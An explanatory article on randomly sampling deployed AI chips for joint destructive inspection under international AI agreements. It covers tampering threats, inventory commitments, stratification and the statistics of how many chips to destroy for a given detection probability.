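# Random sampling of deployed AI chips for joint destructive inspection

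## Why rivals might take apart each other's working AI chips

Random sampling for joint destructive inspection is a proposed way to check that the AI chips in a rival's data centers match an agreed design. It is meant for states that have agreed to limit what they do with AI but do not trust each other to comply. Inspectors would pick a few chips at random from clusters already in use, and both sides would escort them to a laboratory. Technicians there would open the chips, remove their layers one at a time and compare images of each layer with the design, destroying the chips in the process. Semiconductor firms already dismantle chips this way to analyze failures and to fight lawsuits over copied designs, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out. Rival states do not appear to have used the method on each other.

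The chips are accelerators, specialized processors such as Nvidia's H100 that do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. The *host* is the party that owns or operates them. The *inspector* is the rival that wants assurance about them, or a body acting for that rival. In a two-sided agreement, each state would be the host for its own chips and the inspector for the other's. A *tampered chip* is one whose physical hardware or permanently stored code differs from the agreed design in a way that matters to the agreement. *Teardown* is the destructive inspection of a chip.

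### What the inspector fears

Many schemes for verifying AI agreements depend on records that the chips produce. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out one in detail. The chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs it, occasionally copies the part of the AI model in the chip's memory and stores a short fingerprint of the copy. The host must later account for each fingerprint with a transcript of the training run it came from. An inspector can then use the fingerprints and transcripts to work out whether the host trained something that the agreement forbids.

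All of this is worthless if the chip is running different firmware. The assurance that it isn't comes from *attestation*, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it is running. The secret key used for signing is stored in the chip's *root of trust*, a small part that also checks the software and underpins the chip's other security claims. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the H100's maker fuses keys into the chip at manufacture and how a startup process verifies the firmware's signature. A host that has subverted the root of trust can run any software while the chip keeps attesting to the approved code. It could leave a forbidden training run out of the logs, and the logs would still carry a valid signature.

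A chip can be subverted before it reaches the data center. The designer can put a backdoor in the circuit, or the manufacturer can add one. Engineers call these hardware Trojans. The first code a chip runs at startup is also installed at the factory, often in memory that can't be updated later. Baker and colleagues plan for a bad case, in which a government enlists the designer, the manufacturer, the cloud company and the user. The usual ways of gaining confidence in hardware require trusting at least one of them. Without that trust, the inspector has to confirm both that the finished chip matches its stated design and that the design has no hidden functions. Even a sound root of trust, built to a public design, could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip.

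Other tampering happens after delivery, when the host has the chip in its own building for years and can use any tools it chooses to buy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes probes that could read secret information the chip is using from its internal wiring and registers. Altering the chip's logic would likely take something like a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits at microscopic scale.

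One change at the factory can affect thousands of chips at almost no extra cost, but a host tampering with chips in its own racks usually has to attack them one at a time. It is hard to say how much each attack would cost a state, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* leaves the cost per device as an open question.

### Why software checks cannot settle it

Querying the chips over a network is cheap, covers every chip and destroys no hardware, but every answer passes through the part under suspicion. A host that has read out a chip's key can load it into another computer and produce valid signatures there. Asking a harder question won't help, because the signature on the answer will still be valid.

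Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally understand that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both attestation and the rule that the chip accepts only signed firmware. Protective enclosures make this harder. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the best enclosures appear very difficult to bypass based on public evidence, but a state could probably do it. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between today's commercial attestation, which protects customers who share cloud machines, and attestation that would withstand a state with physical possession of the chip.

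Baker and colleagues explain that firmware attests to itself in the usual startup checks, so malicious firmware might pass as legitimate. They still expect attestation to catch cruder attempts to hide malicious firmware, so it is a useful first filter. To catch the rest, they suggest physically scanning the memory that stores the startup code, ideally only the part that holds the first program to run.

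Inspectors can physically examine a chip without destroying it. Shavit argued that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the packaging shows when someone has opened it. That seems right for drilled packages and cut wires. The argument is much weaker for a change made at the factory, because a chip with an extra circuit leaves the production line in an intact package. The extra circuit may be a handful of transistors among the 80 billion on an H100, buried in a chip that can have as many as 100 layers, and it may do nothing unusual in testing until it receives the right trigger. Larger chips can make attacks harder to conduct but also harder to detect, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Inspectors generally have to remove the chip's layers to find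 this kind of change.

### Judging the rest by a few

Teardown destroys the chip, so checking a whole cluster this way would mean destroying it. Inspectors instead have to tear down a few chips and use the results to judge the ones that keep running. That inference holds only if the host could not know in advance which chips would be chosen, so the choice has to be random.

Hosts can probably tolerate losing a modest number of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year even without inspections.

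A hypothetical host of that size runs 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight. The chips came in 100 *lots* of 1,000. A lot is a group of chips made or handled together, so one act of tampering could affect all of them. The host has declared every chip in an *inventory*, which gives each chip's identifier, lot and location. The inspector draws 100 chips at random from the inventory, and the laboratory takes them apart. This example assumes for now that the laboratory never misses a tampered chip.

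Suppose inspectors randomly draw 100 of a host's 100,000 chips. If the host needs 10,000 tampered chips for a forbidden project, the chance that all the drawn chips are clean is less than 3 in 100,000, and no sensible host would run that risk. If 1,000 tampered chips are enough, the draw misses all of them more than a third of the time. If one is enough, the draw misses it 999 times in 1,000.

So the value of the exercise depends heavily on what the inspector wants from it. One purpose is to catch tampering on the scale that a violation requires. Shavit had this in mind. The inspector needs to catch only one chip from each large training run, and a large run uses so many chips that a fairly small sample will include one. The other purpose is to establish whether the inspector can keep trusting attestations from the 99,900 chips left in service. A clean sample supports that trust only weakly,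 because it limits how many tampered chips are likely to remain but doesn't show that any particular chip is sound.

How well random teardown works depends on the rule it is meant to enforce. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sort possible violations by how many compromised devices each would take. Breaking rules on AI development would take a large number. A few would be enough to start breaking rules on fine-tuning or deploying models, though doing so at scale would take more. Smuggling a powerful model out of protected hardware may require only one. Random teardown is therefore a strong check on secret large-scale training but a very poor one on model theft. The two sides have to agree on how many tampered chips would matter before they can decide how many to destroy.

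### What researchers have proposed

The proposals for AI chips all select chips at random, but they differ on when in a chip's life the selection takes place and what happens to the chip afterwards.

Shavit would inspect a sample of chips in service without taking them apart. The inspector could visit the data center, or the host could remove sensitive parts such as storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site. A neutral site may suit a host that does not want a rival's staff in its building. In either place, the inspector would confirm each chip's serial number, read its logs, and check that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism or the hardware that authenticates the firmware. Because the inspection relies on visible damage, it is better at detecting tampering after delivery than tampering at the factory.

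Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes close to this with "tampering detection inspections" at data centers and storage facilities, some of them soon after production. The inspector names a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, the operator provides access to them, and the inspector verifies that they are unaltered. The inspections are meant to detect large numbers of tampered chips, and video surveillance and human informants add further layers of detection. Baker says the scheme illustrates what methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could do and is not a policy suggestion. Baker does not specify how to verify that a chip is unaltered, and lists developing secure, affordable methods for this among the preparations states would still have to make.

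Aarne and Petrie move the destructive testing to the factory. They discuss the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed device that pairs an AI chip with a separate processor inside a secure enclosure. The processor can report on the chip's activity or enforce rules on it. Before delivery, testers would extensively test a small random share of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. They would probe for unexpected behavior, trigger the self-disabling mechanism to check that it works, and image the chip in detail, perhaps for only some of the sample. Customers would then receive devices at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. Inspectors would also make random on-site checks of devices already in use, looking for signs of tampering without taking the devices apart.

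This division of labor is efficient, since a change made in production should show up in production samples. But the sampling helps only with chips made under the new oversight, and clusters running today contain none of these. Also, a device that someone skilfully alters after delivery gets only the less invasive check.

Baker and colleagues (the same Baker as in the 2023 study) come closest to proposing random teardown as a test of hardware that a host already operates. They propose delayering, scanning and circuit verification for a random sample of chips to confirm that a hardware design is authentic, with manufacturing oversight as an alternative or an addition. Examiners would check that the physical layout matches the layout on file, and then that this layout corresponds to the claimed circuit. In response to the objection that this work is too slow, they say that laboratories could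 take several copies of a chip down to different layers at the same time, or examine only the security module. Working in parallel takes more equipment and destroys more chips. They describe all three steps as technically challenging and list matching a scanned layout to its design code as an unsolved research problem.

Destructive testing also appears in a proposal for auditing AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, based on how much confidence an audit can give. An AAL-3 audit could still miss a compromised hardware supply chain. AAL-4 is for conclusions that must hold up against well-resourced cheating, and it might be needed for cooperation between the United States and China. Its methods include "destructive testing of hardware samples to detect possible tampering", hardware attestation and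 unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Their uncertain estimate is that AAL-4 could become feasible in late 2027, but only if significant investment begins soon.

### Practice as of late 2026

A limited search of research papers and news found no government or company that had run or piloted random teardown of working AI chips by late 2026. Related work comes from export control, where the worry is that chips have gone to the wrong country rather than that someone has altered them.

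The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Periodic on-site audits or inventories are one of several options in the bill text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In mid-November 2026 the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the Senate's annual defense legislation, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). An on-site audit can confirm that a chip is in the right building, but it doesn't reveal anything about the chip's circuits.

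Inspectors who only read labels can mistake replica servers for real ones. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

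The closest proposal to random teardown in the export-control literature is a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald call random return requests. Officials would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners a short deadline, for example 24 to 48 hours, to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the identifiers, look for replicas and swapped serial numbers, and send the chips back intact. Avellar and Grunewald class the scheme as novel, meaning that export control does not yet use it. Like random teardown, it would select specific chips at random and remove them from their racks, but staff would not look inside them.

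## Listing and grouping the chips before any are drawn

A random draw can reach only the chips on the list. Suppose the hypothetical host that declared 100,000 accelerators left another 5,000 out of the inventory and tampered with all of those. Inspectors will find nothing wrong whether they tear down 100 listed chips or all 100,000. A clean sample is evidence about the listed chips only, so inspectors need other ways to establish that the list is complete.

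Public records are not enough to list every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect owners' declarations to bring most existing chips under an agreement. They report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, predicts that the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. It also argues that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Inspections of declared sites can find unlisted chips there, but not chips in a data center that the host never declared.

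### What each entry needs

Under the hypothetical agreement Baker described in 2023, states would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and update the reports regularly. This is enough information for counting chips, but teardown requires more because inspectors must recognize the chip they drew and work out who had a chance to alter it.

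The main identifier should be one that the manufacturer burned into the silicon. Shavit notes that inspectors can often read such serial numbers both electronically and physically. But a compromised chip could report a false number, and anyone can print a label. The entry should therefore also give the package and board numbers, so that a forger has to make all three agree with each other and with the manufacturer's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, suggests machine-readable identifiers with a human-readable backup in its 2017 guidance on fuel fabrication plants. It also notes that it is difficult to find identifiers that are cheap, hard to duplicate and able to survive plant conditions.

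Inspectors can use the production lot, arrival date and repair history to work out when and where someone could have tampered with the chip. A useful repair history lists the depot, the dates and any parts that technicians replaced. The rack position lets inspectors find the chip without relying on the host's staff. The firmware version needs a date, because a host could run old firmware for months and update it just before an inspection. Shavit suggests having chips attest to the update earlier.

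The host shouldn't be the only source for these fields. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of a state-of-the-art chip. Inspectors could then compare the host's entries with records that other companies made earlier. This comparison is much less useful if the manufacturer is helping the host cheat.

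### Choosing the unit of selection

Inspectors could draw dies, packages, boards or whole servers. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A package encloses one or more dies, usually with stacks of memory. In the example, each package sits on its own small board and each server holds eight boards.

| Unit drawn | What the laboratory receives | Cost to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Bare silicon, without the package that might show damage | One accelerator, plus work to open the package on site |
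| Package | Silicon, memory and housing | One accelerator, plus work to unsolder it on site |
| Board | The package and the power circuits around it | One accelerator and a brief server shutdown |
| Server | Eight boards, plus general processors, network cards and perhaps storage | Eight accelerators out of service and more exposure of confidential data |

Drawing whole servers yields eight chips per trip, but it can be much more likely to miss tampering than drawing the same number of chips individually. Chips in the same server have usually shared a shipment and a data hall, so they are likely to share any tampering. Suppose the host has altered 1,000 chips, which are all the chips in 125 of its 12,500 servers. If inspectors draw 100 servers and tear down all 800 chips, they will find no altered chips more than a third of the time, which is no better than if they had drawn 100 single chips.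 If they draw 800 chips individually, they will find none only about 3 times in 10,000.

It is sensible to list and draw chips individually but remove each one still attached to its board. The board may hold evidence, such as an added probe, and leaving the chip attached avoids applying heat or tools to the package at the data center. If a package contains two processor dies, its entry in the list should give both identifiers.

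The lost computing time should be small. For a rough estimate, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, the host would lose 10,000 chip-days if 100 chips were drawn, or about 0.03% of what its cluster provides in a year.

### Forming lots and strata

Nuclear inspectors also sort items into groups, called strata, before sampling them. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the items in a stratum should be as similar as possible in the physical and chemical characteristics relevant to verification. For AI chips, the most important similarity is having had the same opportunity for tampering, so two identical H100s belong in different groups if one of them spent a month at a repair depot.

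The designer of an inspection can start by listing the opportunities to alter chips. Someone at the factory could alter a whole production batch, and someone who intercepts a delivery could alter one shipment. A technician at a depot could alter the chips that come in for repair, and staff with access to one data hall could alter the chips in that hall. Each case defines a lot, and the lots overlap because every chip has a production batch, a shipment and a hall. Each chip must belong to exactly one stratum, so the parties have to decide which divisions matter most.

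Dividing the chips into strata that match the pattern of tampering can improve detection without destroying more chips. Suppose a factory has altered every chip in one of the host's 100 production lots. A simple random draw of 100 chips misses that lot more than a third of the time. If inspectors treat each lot as a stratum and draw one chip from each, they are certain to get an altered chip. If the host has instead altered ten chips in every lot, stratifying by lot has no advantage, because both methods miss all the altered chips more than a third of the time.

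A simple random draw can miss a small group entirely. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips have been through a repair depot, a draw of 100 will include two of them on average, but about 13% of the time it will include none. Making these chips a separate stratum guarantees that the sample includes some, at whatever rate the parties set. If the parties divide the chips too finely, however, the sample will contain only a chip or two from each stratum, and inspectors will learn little about any one stratum.

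The host should finalize its list of chips before inspectors decide how to group them. Otherwise, the host could assign tampered chips to the groups it expects inspectors to sample lightly. Inspectors should also check each listed lot number against the lot code that chipmakers commonly burn into the die.

### Fixing the list with a hash

A host that can edit the inventory after the draw can swap a tampered chip for a clean one. A *cryptographic commitment* prevents this by tying the host to one version of the inventory before the host has to show it to anyone. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short string that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The fingerprints in Shavit's logging scheme are hashes.

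The procedure could run as follows:

1. The parties agree on a file format and a hash function, such as SHA-256, which gives a string of 64 characters for a file of any size.
2. The host writes one row per chip, adds a long random number to the file and computes the hash. The random number stops the inspector from testing guesses about the contents.
3. The host gives the inspector the hash and the number of rows, and keeps the file.
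4. On inspection day, the host hands over the file. The inspector computes its hash and compares the result with the stored one.
5. If the two match, the parties settle the strata and draw from that file.

If the host changes one digit of the identifier in row 48,213 after the third step, the inspector will compute a different hash, and both sides will know that the file has changed. To hide the edit, the host would need a different file with the same hash as the original. Nobody has published a practical way to find one for SHA-256.

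Some hosts will not want a rival to see the location of every chip. They could hash each row separately, with its own random number, and then hash the list of row hashes. They can later reveal only the rows that the inspectors draw, and the inspectors can confirm that each belonged to the original list. But the inspectors can't search the hidden rows for duplicates or use them to form strata.

### Testing the list against the building

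A commitment fixes the list even if the list is false, so inspectors have to test its contents. They can pick identifiers from the list at random and ask to see those chips, which exposes entries for chips that are gone. They can also pick rack positions at random, read the identifier of the chip in each and look it up on the list, which exposes chips that have no entry. Baker's scheme includes both checks.

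The second check can find the 5,000 hidden chips that could never be selected for teardown. If the hidden chips sit in the same racks as the listed ones, 100 random readings have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Reading an identifier doesn't damage the chip, so inspectors can take thousands of readings. They should also count all the chips in a few randomly chosen rooms and compare the totals with the list.

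A careful host would put unlisted chips somewhere else in the building. Baker suggests using detection equipment in areas that supposedly contain no chips, checking the building against its declared layout for secret rooms, and watching the exits so that staff can't move chips ahead of the inspectors. A host with several sites could also show inspectors the same chips twice by moving them between visits. Nuclear inspectors call this borrowing, and the IAEA counters it by inspecting the sites at the same time or within a short period.

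Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states granted access. Other checks use records from outside the data center. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for imports far beyond what the declared facilities need. They note that a state could evade customs checks by making chips domestically or using older ones.

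Finally, the totals have to balance. The number of missing chips is the opening count, plus arrivals, minus departures, minus the closing count. If a host starts the year with 99,000 chips, receives 2,500, sends away 1,500 and ends with 99,988, then 12 are missing. In nuclear plants that process powder or gas, the IAEA expects some difference because measurements are imprecise. For countable items, it expects no difference and investigates any it finds.

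### Chips in transit, spares and broken chips

A host that expects a draw may try to get tampered chips off the list by giving a legitimate-sounding reason, such as having shipped them the day before. To prevent this, Baker proposes requiring data centers and storage facilities to hold each chip they receive for a minimum period before shipping it out. Baker compares this to the IAEA's use of "mailbox declarations" but doesn't say how long the period should be.

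Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) describe the nuclear version in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*. Each day the plant operator enters the plant's status into a secure "mailbox", such as a tamper-resistant computer. The operator also agrees to hold incoming and outgoing items for a set number of days. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check that day's declaration against what is in the plant. The operator has already made the declaration, so it can't adjust the figures to suit the visit.

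Shorter holds require more frequent inspections. For a model uranium enrichment plant, Boyer and colleagues paired 6, 10, 14 and 18 inspections a year with holds of 32, 20, 14 and 11 days, aiming for a 50% chance of detecting a diversion large enough to matter. They favored 10 to 14 inspections a year as tolerable for both sides. If the inspection dates are random and independent, each pairing gives an item passing through the plant a little over a 40% chance of being there for at least one inspection.

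An AI host could likewise submit a hash of its inventory every day and reveal the file only when inspectors arrive. Holding periods should also burden an AI host less than a nuclear plant, whose operator can't process incoming material until the hold ends. A newly delivered chip can run during its hold as long as it stays on site, and a departing chip only needs shelf space. Cameras would still have to record from the time an inspection is announced until the inspectors enter, as Boyer and colleagues propose for uranium cylinders.

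Chips in transit need an entry too. Baker would allow chips to travel only between declared sites and for a limited time, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require 14 days' notice of transfers. A simple rule is to keep each chip on the sender's list until the receiver adds it, so that it always has exactly one entry. Inspectors can then match each departure with an arrival. The list should also include spares, even unopened ones. Otherwise the host could store tampered chips as spares and install them after the draw.

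A host could claim that chips are broken to keep them out of the draw, and the claim would be plausible because real failures are common. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the host would lose about 17 chips in an ordinary fortnight. If the host reports 200 failures in the fortnight before a draw, inspectors should ask why. They should keep broken chips in the inventory and eligible for selection. A laboratory can image the layers of a chip that no longer works, although severe damage could destroy some of the evidence.

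Scrapping is harder to handle because it removes the evidence. Baker suggests having inspectors and cameras present when a facility destroys chips, or requiring a long storage period first. Witnesses can confirm that a chip no longer exists, but not whether it was clean. Storage is therefore the better option for teardown, with inspectors allowed to sample the scrap pile before anyone shreds it.

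### Signs of an unreliable list

The IAEA calls an inconsistency in an operator's records, or between the records and what inspectors observe, a *discrepancy*. A few are inevitable in an inventory of 100,000 chips, since a technician who swaps a board at night may forget to record it. Some signs are more worrying:

- The same identifier appears at two locations, or the manufacturer has no record of it.
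- Inspectors find a working chip that has no entry.
- Failures, repairs or outgoing shipments jump shortly before a draw.
- Imports or electricity use are far too high for the declared number of chips.
- The host asks to correct entries after submitting the hash, or closes a room that inspectors have a right to enter.

The pattern of errors usually matters more than their number. Typing errors should be scattered across lots and halls, and should overcount chips about as often as they undercount them. Errors that cluster in one repair depot, or that nearly always leave chips out, suggest concealment. If the host can't explain them, inspectors should postpone the draw until the host has submitted a corrected list with a new hash and they have tested that list. The parties should agree beforehand on how many corrections to allow, or a host could keep making mistakes to put off the draw.

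## How many chips to destroy for a given chance of catching tampering

Once the host has committed to its inventory, the parties have to agree on how many chips the inspectors may destroy. They can calculate this from how many chips the inventory lists, how many tampered chips would matter, and how large a chance of missing them the inspector will accept. The parties have to choose the last two numbers.

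Inspectors should base the number of tampered chips they aim to detect on the violation they want to prevent. Nuclear inspectors do this by dividing the amount of material that would be worth diverting by the amount in each item, as described in a statistical manual from the IAEA (1982). In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium in each, and 1,500 kg would be worth diverting, so a diverter would need the contents of 75 items.

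For AI chips, the equivalent is the computing work that a forbidden project requires, divided by what one chip can do in the time available. Shavit calculated that a projected training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would take a single H100 about 1.47 million days. A host would need about 4,000 H100s to finish in a year, or about 16,000 to finish in three months. These figures assume that every chip works at full capacity throughout. Real training runs fall short of that, so the host would need more chips and would be easier to catch.

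### The chance of a miss

*Detection probability* is the chance that an inspection finds at least one tampered chip when a stated number are present. It equals one minus the chance of missing them all, which is easier to calculate.

Suppose a host has ten chips, two of them tampered with, and inspectors draw three at random. The chance that the first chip is clean is 8/10. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 7/9, and if both are, the chance that the third is clean is 6/8. Multiplying these gives a 47% chance that all three are clean, so the detection probability is 53%.

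For larger numbers it helps to count sets of chips. Let N be the number of chips in the inventory, d the number tampered and n the number that inspectors draw. C(N, n) is the number of different sets of n chips that they could draw from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those sets that contain only clean chips. A fair draw makes every set equally likely, so the detection probability is:

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

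Ten chips can form 120 possible sets of three, and 56 of those contain only clean chips, which gives the same 47% (56/120). The formula assumes that the laboratory recognizes every tampered chip it opens, which is too generous and will need correcting later.

### From a chance to a sample size

Inspectors planning a visit start with the chance of a miss they can accept, usually written β, and need to work out how many chips to destroy. For a detection probability of 95%, β is 0.05. A computer can find the number by trying larger and larger samples until the chance of a miss drops to β. A short formula also gives the number, and makes it easier to see what the number depends on.

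To derive it, follow the tampered chips instead of the draws. The first tampered chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, all n places in the sample go to the other N − 1 chips, so the second tampered chip stays out with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). This continues to the last tampered chip, whose probability is 1 − n/(N − d + 1). The denominators are usually close together, so little is lost by replacing each of them with their midpoint, N − (d − 1)/2. The chance that all d chips stay out is then about:

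β ≈ (1 − n / (N − (d − 1)/2))^d

Solving for n gives the working formula, with the result rounded up to a whole chip:

n ≈ (N − (d − 1)/2) × (1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA manual gives the same formula, written in terms of amounts of nuclear material, as its more precise approximation. Its main formula, n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)), leaves out the midpoint correction and gives a sample of 470 for the fuel plant with 12,000 items. The main formula slightly overestimates the number of samples needed. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, IAEA statisticians Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation saves at most three samples in any case relevant to nuclear safeguards.

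For the hypothetical host with 100,000 chips, a 95% chance of detection requires these samples:

| Tampered chips | Share of inventory | Chips to destroy | IAEA's main formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 298 | 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,950 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 25,886 | 25,887 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 | 95,000 |

If a tenth as many chips have been tampered with, inspectors need a sample about ten times as large to have the same chance of finding at least one, until the sample becomes a large part of the fleet. If only one chip has been tampered with, they have to destroy 95% of the fleet to have a 95% chance of finding it. Certainty is impractical even when tampering is common. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been tampered with, inspectors could draw all 99,000 clean ones first, so they would have to destroy 99,001 chips to guarantee finding a tampered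 one.

Baker used a simpler formula in 2023, n = log β / log(1 − d/N), which treats each draw as if inspectors had put the previous chip back. It works well when the sample is small, giving 299 chips when 1,000 have been tampered with, but fails when the sample is large. For a single tampered chip, it gives a sample of 299,572, about three times the number of chips the host has.

The 95% chance of detection is also a choice. If the sample must detect tampering with 1,000 chips, a 90% chance of detection requires destroying 229 chips and a 99% chance requires 458. Plant inspectors vary the level with the stakes. Guidance from NAPPO, the plant-protection organization for North America, gives 99% as common for plants meant for planting, and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. A pest on a living plant is more likely to spread. By the same logic, an agreement whose violation could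 be catastrophic should use 99%, which requires destroying only 160 more chips than 95%.

### One tampered chip fails the group

These sample sizes are all for a *zero-acceptance plan*, under which one confirmed tampered chip fails the whole group. The rule comes from industrial quality control, where a buyer tests a few items from a delivery to decide whether to accept the rest. In an example from PharmTech (2009) that uses the industrial standard Z1.4, a company receives 1,000 units of a less critical raw material, tests 32, and accepts the delivery only if none are defective.

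Inspectors shouldn't copy their sample sizes from such a standard. PharmTech describes the plan by its 95% acceptance rate for deliveries with 0.16% defective units. That figure is useful to a supplier who doesn't want good deliveries sent back, but an inspector looking for tampering needs to know how bad a delivery can be and still pass. Under the same plan, a delivery with about 9% defective units would pass about one time in 20.

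Other industrial sampling plans tolerate a few defects, since even good factories make some. But if the parties agreed to overlook one tampered chip in the sample, they would have to inspect about 470 chips instead of 298 for the same protection. The IAEA uses zero acceptance because it keeps the amount of inspection to a minimum. The rule also suits tampering, because nobody adds a hidden circuit by accident. The laboratory can still raise a false alarm, so it has to confirm what it finds.

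### Why the share matters more than the fleet

If 1% of the chips in a fleet of 100,000 have been tampered with, a random sample of 298 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each draw has about a 1% chance of hitting a tampered chip, so the chance that all 298 miss is about 0.99^298, or 5%. These odds are about the same for a larger fleet with the same share of tampered chips, so inspectors don't need to test a fixed percentage of the fleet.

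Fleet size does have a small effect because inspectors don't put chips back. Every clean chip they remove makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit a tampered one, and this is noticeable only in a small fleet. With 1% tampered and a 95% detection probability, the samples are:

| Chips in the fleet | Tampered chips | Chips to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
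| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

Small hosts therefore have good reason to object. A company with 1,000 chips would have to destroy a quarter of them to get the same assurance that a company with a million chips gets by destroying 0.03%.

Fleet size matters again when the parties care about a fixed number of tampered chips rather than a share of the fleet. If a project needs 1,000 tampered chips, they make up 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.1% of a fleet of a million, so the sample needed for the same chance of detection rises from 298 to 2,990.

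If two rivals have unequal stocks, the one with more chips must lose more of them to give the same chance of catching a given number of tampered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that attributes 1.12 million frontier AI chips to China. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of 10,000 tampered chips, inspectors would have to destroy about 334 chips from a stock of that size and about 3,350 from a stock ten times as large. Each loss is about 0.03% of the stock, and presenting the bargain as a percentage may be easier.

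### What a clean sample of 298 permits one to say

If the laboratory takes apart 298 of the 100,000 chips and finds no tampering, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the listed chips have been tampered with. If 1,000 or more had been, a random sample of this size would have caught at least one of them at least 95% of the time.

The probability that the host is honest after a clean sample depends on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand, so a 95% chance of catching tampering does not translate directly into a 95% probability of honesty. If an inspector thinks the host has altered either 1,000 chips or none, and considers the two equally likely, a clean sample lowers the probability of tampering from 50% to about 5%. If intelligence reports had already made the inspector 90% sure of tampering, the same result lowers it only to about 31%, and it would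 be reasonable for the inspector to ask for another draw.

Passing the inspection is also weak evidence against smaller numbers of tampered chips. A host with 200 tampered chips would pass about 55% of the time. Likewise, NAPPO notes that sampling for pests can show, with a known confidence, that an infestation is below some level, but can never prove that the pest is absent.

Repeated sampling raises the chance of catching tampering. If inspectors draw about 75 chips each quarter, they have a 53% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered chips in the first draw and a 95% chance by the end of the year. The 95% figure holds only if the same tampered chips stay in the inventory all year. If the host alters 1,000 chips in November, those chips face only one draw by the end of the year, so the chance of catching any of them is 53%.

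### When the laboratory misses tampered chips

*Test sensitivity* is the chance that the laboratory recognizes a tampered chip when it inspects one. It may well be below 100% for a well-hidden circuit.

Suppose the sensitivity is 70%. Each draw from a fleet with 1% tampered chips has a 0.7% chance of exposing one, so a sample of 298 has a detection probability of about 88% instead of 95%. To get back to 95%, inspectors can divide the original sample by the sensitivity, which gives about 426 chips (298 / 0.7). The sample for 10,000 tampered chips rises from 29 to 42.

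A 95% chance of catching tampering is achievable only if at least three chips have been tampered with. If there is only one tampered chip, the laboratory could take apart the entire fleet and still have a 30% chance of missing it. If there are two, destroying the entire fleet gives a 91% chance of detection.

Dividing by the sensitivity also assumes that the laboratory's misses are independent from chip to chip. This may be badly wrong, because a laboratory might recognize seven of ten kinds of tampering nearly every time and the other three never. If the host has used one of those three on all 1,000 chips, the laboratory will miss it in every chip it inspects. An inspector who considers all ten kinds equally likely therefore can't raise the detection probability above 70%, however many chips the host gives up.

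The same problem affects shortcuts. Examining only a chip's security module, for example, would save much work but miss any change elsewhere on the chip. Real laboratories will probably make both kinds of error, so spending on a better laboratory may improve detection more than spending on extra chips. Even if misses are independent, raising the sensitivity from 70% to 90% cuts the sample from 426 chips to 331.

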